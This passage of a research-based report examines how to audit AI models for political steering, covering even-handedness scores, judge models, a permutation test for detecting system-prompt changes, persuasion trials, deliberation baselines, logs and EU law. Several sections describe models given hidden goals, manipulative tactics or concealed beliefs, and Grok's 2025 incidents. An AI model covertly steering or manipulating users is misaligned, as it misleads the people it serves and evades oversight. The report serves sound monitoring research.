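The researchers average each set of grades into a percentage. They use two scores because either one alone is easy to do well on. An assistant will look balanced if it fills every answer with caveats, and helpful if it writes propaganda for anyone.

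They also ran Anthropic's public even-handedness test on the same models. It pairs requests from opposing sides too, but it mainly measures whether the model treats them comparably, by helping with both or declining both.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
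| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 78.8% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 71.5% | 25.2% |

The same models can score 90 percent on one test and below 40 on another because the tests measure different things. A model can agree to write both essays and still write one of them with more conviction. A company that publishes only an even-handedness score is therefore making a narrower claim than readers may think.

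Anthropic's latest even-handedness score is higher still, at 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The score comes from *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic used or what graded them. It ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge model from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. This is encouraging but imprecise, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90 percent.

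OpenAI's test grades each reply separately for five kinds of bias, so it doesn't directly measure unequal effort for the two sides, which is the fault in the Islam and Christianity example. Journalists have also run tests, with less favorable results. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, reports that The Washington Post found a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT 80 percent of the time, and some in Claude and Grok.

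A weakness of matched prompts is that someone has to decide what matches. Phan and colleagues pair Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with Marjorie Taylor Greene, empathy with logic, and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. If one of two politicians has told more documented falsehoods, an accurate reply will be harsher about that politician, and the test will count the difference as bias. The problem is smaller for requests such as "write the best case for this policy", where the assistant isn't reporting facts about two unlike things.

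The consistency percentages also leave out direction, although the judge records which side each biased pair favours. A model that favoured the left in half of the pairs and the right in the other half could get the same score as one that always favoured the left. Only the second would be steering, so an auditor should report the directions as well.

A high score also guarantees little if the developer has trained for it. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to train a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on their two measures. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, both higher than any commercial model they tried. They used a different judge for the final scores and also checked the model on Anthropic's test, where its score rose from 82 to 98 percent. The training therefore carried over to new requests, but these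 were all single questions, and a user may reveal their politics over many turns.

### Models as judges

A judge model that leans left could mistake a left-leaning reply for a balanced one. To check for this, Phan and colleagues had four models grade the same replies, and they report that the ranking stayed the same across judges. Their own trained model came first overall under every judge, but the order of the commercial models is less stable. On sentiment consistency, GPT-5.5 ranks third of six when GPT-5.5 is the judge and last when Gemini 3.1 Pro is, while Grok 4.3 moves from last to third. Scores also vary by judge, with Claude Opus 4.7 getting 64.3 percent for helpfulness from GPT-5.5 and 45.1 percent from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

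Differences like these make it unwise to rank products that are a few points apart, or to compare scores from two companies that use different judges. They don't show that judges favour their own company's model, since Claude comes first on sentiment whether the judge is Claude or DeepSeek.

Agreement between model judges would not show that the replies are neutral either, because models with a shared political lean could overlook the same loaded phrase. All six of Törnberg and Schimmel's models leaned left on blank survey questions. The obvious check is to have people from both parties grade a sample of the replies.

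Auditors can also test a judge with replies whose slant they already know. For their training data, Phan and colleagues told models to write answers that looked neutral but had a covert left-wing or right-wing spin. If an auditor added equal numbers of each to the replies being judged, a fair judge should catch both kinds equally often. The planted replies would also show how much slant the judge can miss. Without this step, an audit that reports no bias may simply have been unable to detect it, like the TikTok pilot whose accounts had never acquired a political profile.

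### Detecting a change

Matched prompts test an assistant as it is on one day, but a company can alter a system prompt overnight. Metaxa and Engler note that developers are inconsistent about disclosing such changes. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that can detect a change from replies alone, without a judge model or a score for slant.

1. *Sample.* Choose some open-ended questions on a sensitive topic. Put each one to the assistant several times and save the replies. Do the same again later.
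2. *Embed.* Use a separate model to turn each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. *Compare the means.* Average the embeddings in the old batch, do the same for the new batch, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages. It is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction, and lower the more they differ.
4. *Shuffle.* For each question, mix the old and new replies and deal them at random into two piles of the original size. Calculate the similarity again, and repeat this many times.
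5. *Decide.* Count how often a shuffle gave a similarity as low as the real one. If 12 shuffles in 1,000 did, the P value is 0.012. Below 0.05, report a change.

The last two steps form a permutation test. If the assistant has not changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and shuffling them among the replies should make little difference. Shuffling within each question ensures that replies about abortion are never compared with replies about taxes.

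To try it out, Kröger and Barkett changed the system prompts of several models. Some of the altered prompts assigned the model a religious faith. Others assigned it a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief. The test questions for that second group covered politics in general but not the theory. Each set included controls with unchanged prompts.

| Alteration | Model | Changes detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
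|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
| Conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

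The Grok 4 result matters most for real products because it used the long system prompt that xAI, Grok's developer, had published. But Kröger and Barkett wrote only one altered version of the prompt, so all 37 detections were of the same change, and a subtler edit might have gone undetected.

The test is also sensitive to changes that don't matter. Even a typing error in a system prompt can trigger it, and an ordinary model update presumably would too. It detects that the replies have changed but not how, so somebody still has to read them or run a matched-prompt test to find out whether they now favour one side. At a threshold of 0.05, a monitor that checked 100 topics every week would also raise about five false alarms a week even if the assistant never changed.

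More fundamentally, the test compares an assistant only with its own past. If xAI had launched Grok with a slant, every batch would contain it and the test would correctly find no change. A slow drift could also go undetected if the auditor compares each week with the one before, so comparing each week with the first batch is safer. And because the test compares averages, it could miss a change that makes an assistant more flattering to both sides, unless the auditor samples each persona separately.

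Grok's 2025 incidents are the best-known real cases. For several hours in May, it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about other things. xAI said the change to Grok's instructions was unauthorised, and news reports cited by Kröger and Barkett traced it to an employee. The July episode, which Metaxa and Engler call the "MechaHitler" incident, was a series of antisemitic posts in which Grok gave itself that name. Both incidents were obvious without statistics, and the detector would be more useful for changes that users don't notice. But researchers can't check how it would have done even on the obvious May change, because xAI never published the altered prompt.

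The May incident also shows how much timing matters. Metaxa and Engler's monitor, AI Watchman, asks language models questions on hundreds of topics every week. It detected a possible rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer about abortion in September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion pills. The rate was back to normal a week later. Weekly sampling could miss a change that lasts only a few hours. In 2024, an MIT team put election questions to a dozen models almost daily, and Fortune (2025) quotes its conclusion that models "can be sensitive to steering".

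### The product and the developer interface

Most of these tests access the model through the company's developer interface, or API. The public uses an app or a website, where the company may add a system prompt, web search, memory and filters. An auditor using the API may therefore be testing a system that few voters use.

This became a public dispute just before the 2026 US midterm elections. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions about how to vote. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of October's answers were wrong or out of date. Claude did worst, with about one wrong answer in three. It once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

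Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The group replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface, according to McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an NPR story. If so, the objection explains little of Claude's error rate, but the group could give that reply only because it had tested both interfaces. The test measured accuracy, not slant, and wrong deadlines would steer an election only if they reached one party's voters more than the other's.

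Phan and colleagues measured how much the interface can affect slant. On claude.ai, but not through the API, Anthropic adds a published system prompt with an instruction to be even-handed. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 with and without that prompt, adding it themselves to imitate the website.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| API alone | 39.3% | 64.3% |
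| API with the website's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

With the system prompt, Claude treated the two sides more alike but gave fewer fully helpful answers. Neither score applies everywhere, since some people use Claude through other companies' software, which may send a different system prompt or none. A claim about claude.ai needs evidence from the website itself, because even the test with the system prompt lacked whatever else the website adds, such as a user's stored memories.

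An auditor can add the app's system prompt to API tests only if the company has published it, and Metaxa and Engler point out that filters and other software around a model can also alter its answers. So an auditor can use the API, which is cheap, to find questions on which an assistant seems slanted, and then repeat those questions on the app with real accounts. If the results differ, the app's matter more because those are the answers the public sees. The auditor still needs to test the app when the API shows no slant, because a company could steer its users with a system prompt that the API never uses.

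## What should an assistant be compared with in an experiment on people?

Researchers who want to know how an assistant affects its users' beliefs have to decide what the other group in the experiment will do, because assistants have no obvious baseline. A social media feed can be compared with one in chronological order, but an assistant's replies don't exist until somebody asks for them.

### Five possible baselines

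| What the other group uses | What the comparison measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | The assistant's total effect, including ordinary learning | Whether any other source would have had the same effect |
| Web search | The effect of asking an assistant instead of looking things up | Any slant that search results share |
| Another assistant | The difference between two products | Any slant that both products share |
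| The same assistant with a different system prompt | The effect of the provider's instructions | Any slant from the model's training |
| A balanced human briefing | How far the assistant departs from information that people accept as fair | Any slant in the briefing |

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, used two of these baselines. They randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help, in one experiment on US crime rates and another on vaccine safety. The ChatGPT users learnt more than the people with no help, but mostly did about as well as the Google users, so the size of ChatGPT's effect depended on the baseline.

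"No assistant" can also mean several things. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested four chatbots, the control participants watched a non-political video or looked at a blank page. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group talk to the same models about travel, so that the experience of using a chatbot couldn't explain any difference. If a trial withheld ChatGPT for a month, people would look elsewhere for answers, so the trial would measure ChatGPT's effect relative to the search engines, news and friends that replaced it. This comparison is probably closest to what people mean when they ask whether a product has changed anyone's mind.

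Web search is the most natural substitute for an assistant, but the search group will also read a language model's answers unless the researchers hide features such as Google's AI Overviews. Researchers who don't hide these features should at least record them.

Comparing one assistant with another can easily miss steering. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six companies' models affected people's views. If all six push users the same way, an experiment comparing any two of them won't detect it.

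A different system prompt is the right baseline for the narrower purpose of testing a change to the prompt. For example, xAI could test whether an edit to Grok's instructions had changed users' opinions by randomly giving some users the old instructions and others the new ones. Any slant Grok had learnt in training would affect both groups and cancel out.

Random assignment also has a limit that matters more for assistants than for feeds. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. Their conversations will be very different, so the experiment can show the average effect of assigning people to that chatbot but not, without further assumptions, the effect of the incivility itself. Researchers would face the same problem if they compared the opinions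 of users whose replies were more or less slanted. Assistants adapt to the person asking, so people who got slanted replies may have held different views from the start.

### What models can do when researchers tell them to persuade

The largest experiments on people have tested how persuasive a model can be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, run in the UK with 19 models and 707 political issues. They had 76,977 participations, which may count some people more than once, and over 91,000 conversations.

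Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and then rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points relative to the control group, while one from August 2024 moved them by 8.6. The two versions are about the same size and differ in the further training OpenAI gave them. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. A routine update can therefore make an assistant considerably more persuasive, perhaps without the company intending it.

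Conversations with a model changed people's views 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

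| | Average of all versions tested | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift among all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among those who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The evidence suggests that the models in the table didn't persuade people by lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming detectably more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the total number of claims, and the extra claims were often wrong. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pushed to supply facts eventually runs out of true ones. So a company that finds its assistant's claims are accurate still can't rule out steering, because a model that makes only true claims may still be very persuasive.

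Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later. The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). In the United States, the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

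In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, even though they were told to stick to facts. An assistant that is equally willing to argue for either side could therefore still misinform one side's readers more often.

How large these effects seem depends on what they are compared with. Vargiu and Nai point out that Lin's shifts are larger than the average effect of political advertising, but the advertising figures come from other studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot or to a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The two persuaded people by almost exactly the same amount. This comparison is cleaner because both groups were in the same experiment, but it covered three policy issues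 and no candidates.

Later work compared AI with stronger human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), they included four world debating champions, and the AI was still more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

### Why this is not evidence of steering in ordinary use

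A persuasive assistant steers its users only if it pushes them in a consistent direction. Lin's team randomly chose which candidate each model would support so that the experiment wouldn't shift opinion overall. The models did persuade participants, but they hardly steered them as a group.

People also have to talk to the assistant about politics. Very roughly,

average shift among all users = share of users who discuss the issue × average push per user who does

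where pushes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a tenth of an assistant's users discuss immigration with it in a month. If the company had told it to argue for lower immigration and it moved each of them by 10 points, the average for all users would move by 1 point. If it had no such instructions and a slight lean that moved each of them by half a point, the average would move by 0.05. An experiment that finds the 10 points doesn't show which of these situations the public is in.

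Ordinary political use also differs from these experiments. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that, in collections of real conversations, 89.5 percent of users' political messages are for seeking information, writing or processing documents. Many of these users want help with a public service or a form. Lin's participants, by contrast, knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions outside a survey.

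These experiments are still relevant to a company's claims, because whoever writes the system prompt could tell the model to persuade users at any time. Ordinary use could also have larger effects than the experiments measured, since hundreds of small pushes over a year might add up to more than one nine-minute argument. The models were persuasive because they supplied many relevant facts, which people also want from a helpful answer. An assistant that consistently chose facts from one side could therefore change its users' beliefs without any instruction to persuade them.

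### Hidden goals and everyday advice

Two papers come closer to ordinary use by hiding the model's aim from the user. In the larger one, from Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model attempted manipulation separately from whether the attempts worked. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

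About a third of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The rest, the baseline group, read cards that favoured one side.

A judge model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the model with manipulative instructions, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the model without them. On public policy, both versions changed more people's beliefs and made more people willing to sign a petition than the cards did. But the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions, despite the difference in how often they used manipulative tactics.

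The tactics made more difference on other subjects. In the finance study, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing beliefs, and in the health study it got more people to switch sides. Still, the policy result is a reason not to use a count of manipulative phrases to estimate an assistant's influence, since a company could reduce that count to zero and still shift opinion by other means.

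Akbulut and colleagues also found that conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less belief change. This doesn't prove that the appeals reduced belief change, because the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

The baseline affected these results too. In the health study, the chatbot version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. Those cards were presented as reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, so the chatbot may have looked weak only by comparison. Both chatbot versions also had a hidden goal, so the study provides no evidence on whether Gemini influences people when nobody has given it one.

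The other study, known as PUPPET, did include ordinary assistants. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then discussed their question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 exchanges and rated the statement again.

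Some participants got an assistant with a hidden incentive to serve the system's owner, for instance by encouraging unnecessary spending. Others got one with a hidden incentive to serve the user, for instance by pointing out cheaper options. The rest got one with no hidden incentive. Each version came with or without access to the participant's personal profile, which made six groups.

Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average. The median change was near zero, but some people's ratings changed a lot (the standard deviation was about 22). The average doesn't estimate the effect of a hidden incentive, because it pools all six groups, including those whose assistant had no hidden incentive, and because the harmful and helpful incentives pushed ratings in opposite directions. To estimate the effect of a harmful incentive, a researcher would have to subtract the average change in the groups without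 an incentive from the average change in the groups with a harmful one.

PUPPET's clearest result is that automated measures from earlier research, which auditors might use in place of people, are a poor guide to how far people's beliefs move. Shen and colleagues ran nine of these measures on the transcripts, including detectors of lies and of manipulation. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to the change in people's beliefs, and the correlation was a weak 0.14 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The detectors may still recognise manipulative language well. Four language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but three of the four got the average size of the shift wrong.

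### Ordinary chatbots, search engines and voter guides

The trial most like ordinary political use came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared people who used a chatbot with people who used a search engine. The 2,858 participants rated how strongly they believed true and false statements on political issues, researched two of the issues and rated the statements again.

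According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell by almost exactly the same amount among people who used a chatbot as among those who used search. This held for all four issues in the trial, and even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive.

The result is good evidence that chatbots don't leave people worse informed than search engines do. It is weaker evidence about steering, because someone could learn five true facts that all favour lower immigration, score better on a knowledge test and change his mind about the policy. Instructions to persuade moved opinions by 8 points or more in Hackenburg's experiments, but here they made no difference to what people learnt. A knowledge test can apparently miss persuasion altogether, so a trial of steering has to measure opinions as well.

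Ash, Galletta and Opocher followed people for longer, surveying California voters three times in the weeks around the November 2024 vote. They randomly gave voters either the usual digital voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official guide's information. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures better and were less overconfident. The baseline was well chosen, because both groups had the same official information in different forms. But BallotBot was a special-purpose tool that drew on a vetted source, so the results don't carry over to ChatGPT or Grok, which can answer from anything they have learnt or found online.

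No published trial seems to have randomly given people a general assistant, or withheld it, for several weeks and then compared their political beliefs, so assistants don't yet have an equivalent of the Facebook and X experiments.

### Deliberation as a baseline

A balanced briefing is the only one of the five baselines that can help separate welcome from unwelcome influence. Hewitt and colleagues based their test, DeliberationBench, on an elaborate version of it called a deliberative poll. In such a poll, the organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organisers survey them again. The change between the surveys is an estimate of how the public's views would move if people had time to think.

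The researchers took the results of four American polls that a Stanford laboratory had run between 2019 and 2023, covering 65 proposals on subjects such as voting reform, taxes, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, none of which was told to persuade anyone. Three quarters of the participants used the model as a discussion partner on one of the policy topics, and the other quarter talked to it about travel.

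For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after the chats with the average change after deliberation. If deliberation had raised support for ranked-choice voting and lowered support for a certain tax, a model would score well by moving support in the same directions.

The two sets of changes were positively associated, both for proposals about US politics (P = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (P = 0.01). There was no such association in the travel group. About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on US politics and 1.30 on chatbots, though some of that is noise, since people rarely give the same answers twice. The shifts were modest compared with those in Hackenburg's experiments.

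Deliberation had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the chats unexpectedly left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which strangers with opposing views are less likely to do. They didn't test this, but it fits the audits in which assistants adapted their answers to the user's politics.

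The main argument for this standard is that people can accept it without agreeing on where opinion should move. A conservative and a liberal who disagree about taxes may still agree that balanced materials and open discussion are a fair way to change someone's mind. Participants in deliberative polls also learn about the issues, and they change their views mainly for reasons they recognise as good.

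Hewitt and colleagues raise several objections to their own benchmark. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing, and no choice is entirely neutral. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Results also go out of date, so the test leaves out immigration, where the facts had changed since the last poll. And an assistant might do better than the poll, for example by supplying an important fact that the briefing omitted, but would score worse on the benchmark for it.

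A positive association can also hide differences between a model's effects and those of deliberation. It is measured across all the proposals, so a model could shift opinion the same way as deliberation on most of them and the opposite way on taxes. It also ignores the size of the shifts, since the correlation would stay the same if every shift doubled. And a model would do well if it flattered or misled its users towards the conclusions of a deliberative poll. The researchers accept this last point and advise developers not to train models to match the benchmark.

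A good result on DeliberationBench is therefore not evidence that a model leaves people's beliefs unchanged. These six models changed beliefs, and if deliberation moves people toward one side of an issue, a model that matches it pushes them the same way, which is steering. The benchmark is more useful for finding proposals on which a model and public deliberation moved opinions in opposite directions, so that researchers can investigate why.

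### A trial that would test a deployed assistant

The missing experiment would give an assistant to a random subset of people, let them use it as they like, and measure everyone's beliefs before and after. A company is best placed to run this experiment because it can maintain a holdout group, as Twitter did. But withholding an assistant affects people's work and studies, so the trial should include only people who have agreed to take part.

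The trial needs both people who are new to assistants and habitual users. Turning on X's algorithmic feed changed users' opinions but turning it off did not, and assistants may likewise have effects that persist after people stop using them. Researchers could offer newcomers a free subscription, giving it to half of them immediately and the other half after the study ends. They could pay a random half of the habitual users to stop using assistants until the study ends.

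Some people in the holdout group will use a rival product, or the free version on a friend's phone. The researchers should ask about this, but still compare people by their original group, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

A third group could receive balanced briefings on a few issues, to find out whether any shift in beliefs is welcome. If both the assistant and the briefing led people to lower their estimates of immigration and soften their views on it, the assistant would probably be correcting a common mistake. If only the assistant had that effect, the company would need to explain why.

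The surveys should cover many policy questions and some unrelated ones, so that participants can't easily guess what the study is about. What people know about a study can change its result. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk each of 2,144 Americans out of a belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Warning participants beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the persuasion by 28 percent, and people who saw the warning argued back more. A consent form that announced a test for political bias might have a similar effect and make the assistant look safer than it is. The form could truthfully describe a study of how people use AI and what they think about current affairs, and the researchers could explain the rest at the end.

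Researchers should report results for left-wing and right-wing users separately so that opposite shifts don't cancel out. They should survey everyone again a month or more after the trial, because more than half of the persuasive effect in Hackenburg's follow-up had faded by then. The company should keep the assistant unchanged during the trial or record every change, to avoid a dispute like the one over Facebook's emergency measures.

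Such a trial would need far more people than a laboratory study, because most participants would discuss politics only occasionally and the average effect would be small. Researchers could ask some participants to look up two or three assigned issues each week. This would make an effect easier to detect, but participants would be using the assistant less naturally.

University researchers could run a smaller version without any company's permission by buying subscriptions and giving them away at random. But they couldn't stop the company from changing the model partway through. Recruitment would also get harder every month, because they would need adults who don't already use an assistant and fewer of them remain.

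## What conversation records could show, and who can see them

A company that runs an assistant can use real conversations, rather than simulated users, to find out how the assistant answers questions about immigration. Every message and reply passes through the company's servers, so unless the company deletes them, it has a record of what the assistant wrote to millions of people last week. Outsiders have seen very little of this material.

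### What logs add

An audit with simulated users depends on the auditor's guesses about what people ask and how they ask it. Bisbee and colleagues' simulated users kept arguing until they thought they had won or never would win, and the experiment couldn't show how many real users would persist like that. Logs contain the questions people actually typed, in their actual proportions. Many logs also come from accounts with months of stored memories, which few simulated users have.

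With a random sample of logs, researchers can estimate prevalence, the share of conversations in which something happens. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 sampled conversations concern immigration, and 80 of those 1,000 contain a reply that clearly favours one side. Slanted replies on immigration occur in 0.16 percent of all conversations, or in 8 percent of conversations about immigration. A company would probably quote the lower figure and its critics the higher one, so researchers who publish a prevalence need to specify which conversations it is a share of.

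Logs also record short-lived changes that a weekly audit could miss. If xAI kept its logs, they contain the replies from the few hours in May 2025 when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide".

### What logs leave out

Like a feed's records, an assistant's logs have no built-in baseline. If conservatives get more conservative replies, the assistant may be adapting to them, or they may be asking different questions. Researchers could partly solve this problem by replaying messages, much as Hosseinmardi's team replayed viewing histories on YouTube. They would send the opening message of each of 1,000 conversations about immigration to the same model several times, without the user's stored memories. A consistent difference between the old replies and the new ones would be evidence of how the memories had affected the replies. This works best for opening messages, because a user's second message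 responds to the reply they originally got. It also requires the old model, which the company may have retired.

Logs don't measure belief either. Someone who asks for the best arguments against immigration may agree with them or may be writing an essay, and people rarely come back to tell an assistant that it changed their mind. A change in belief is also hard to infer from the text, as Shen and colleagues found when they ran automated measures on transcripts. Logs are therefore much better evidence for the output and sameness claims than for the belief claim.

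### The records a study would need

A folder of conversations would not be enough, because researchers also need to know what produced each reply.

| Record | Use in a study of steering | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of conversations, with dates and countries | Estimating how often replies are slanted, and in which direction | Researchers see only the conversations that someone chose to show them |
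| Every past system prompt, with dates | Checking for partisan instructions, and comparing replies before and after an edit | An edit looks the same as a change in what users ask |
| Model version behind each reply | Separating the effects of updates from those of edits to the prompt | A model update looks like a deliberate change of instructions |
| Logs of experiments on users | Comparing randomly assigned groups | There is no fair baseline |
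| Memory settings and custom instructions | Finding out how far replies depend on what the product has stored | Researchers can't tell why two users got different answers |

The experiment logs may be the most valuable of these. If OpenAI had tested two system prompts on randomly assigned groups of users, researchers could compare the slant of each group's replies without worrying that the groups had asked different kinds of questions. System prompts and version dates contain no personal data, so a company can't cite user privacy as a reason to withhold them. Anthropic already publishes the system prompt for claude.ai.

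### ChatGPT's new status in the EU

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first language model in the strictest category of the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search function's EU users at 159.1 million a month, about three and a half times the threshold. That figure is an average for the six months to March 2026, according to Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

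From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the service poses, including those to elections. It must also submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of its global annual revenue.

ChatGPT often writes an answer where Google would list links, but the Act's definition of a search engine covers results "in any format". The legal site Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) made this point in February when it argued for the designation. The harder problem is that ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" for this reason, but doesn't specify whether the new duties cover ordinary chat.

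The Next Web cites a Politico report that most conversations will fall outside the Act. On that reading, the Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but not when they discuss with ChatGPT whom to vote for. Researchers who study steering would mostly want records of the second kind of conversation.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way around this. OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and of "related systems", and the chat function could count as one. But they mention that the Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network and left out the messaging, which is a precedent for regulating only part of a product.

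A boundary between search and chat would be awkward to apply, because one conversation can cross it several times. A user may ask who is running for office, which triggers a web search, and then ask which candidate is toughest on immigration, which the model may answer from what it learnt in training. Researchers who received only the replies that used search would see only part of the conversation, and that part wouldn't be a random sample, since the model usually decides when to search.

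The Act also fits chatbots imperfectly. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, observes that legislators designed it for services that spread other people's content, whereas a chatbot also creates its own. He still thinks the designation is defensible and expects other chatbots with search functions to be designated once they have enough users. Until Claude is designated, researchers can't use these rules to request its records.

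### What Article 40 could deliver

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers only public data. On X that includes most posts, but ChatGPT conversations are private, so researchers could get very little of what the assistant writes. Some users publish links to their chats, but these are a poor sample because people tend to share funny or shocking replies. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the adverts it shows in ChatGPT, which would help researchers study whether political or commercial messages reach users through adverts.

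The paragraph may be more useful as legal protection for audits. Pecher and colleagues relied on the Act when they ran simulated accounts on TikTok, and an auditor of ChatGPT's search function could try the same argument. OpenAI might reply that an answer written for one account isn't public.

Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, so researchers could in principle use it to get everything in the table above. A vetted researcher might ask for a random sample of the conversations in which German users sought information about immigration in the six weeks before an election, along with the sources ChatGPT retrieved and the system prompt then in force. OpenAI could object that it no longer has chats that users have deleted, or that the system prompt is a trade secret. If it persuaded the Irish regulator that ordinary chat isn't part of the designated service, the request would cover only replies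 that used search.

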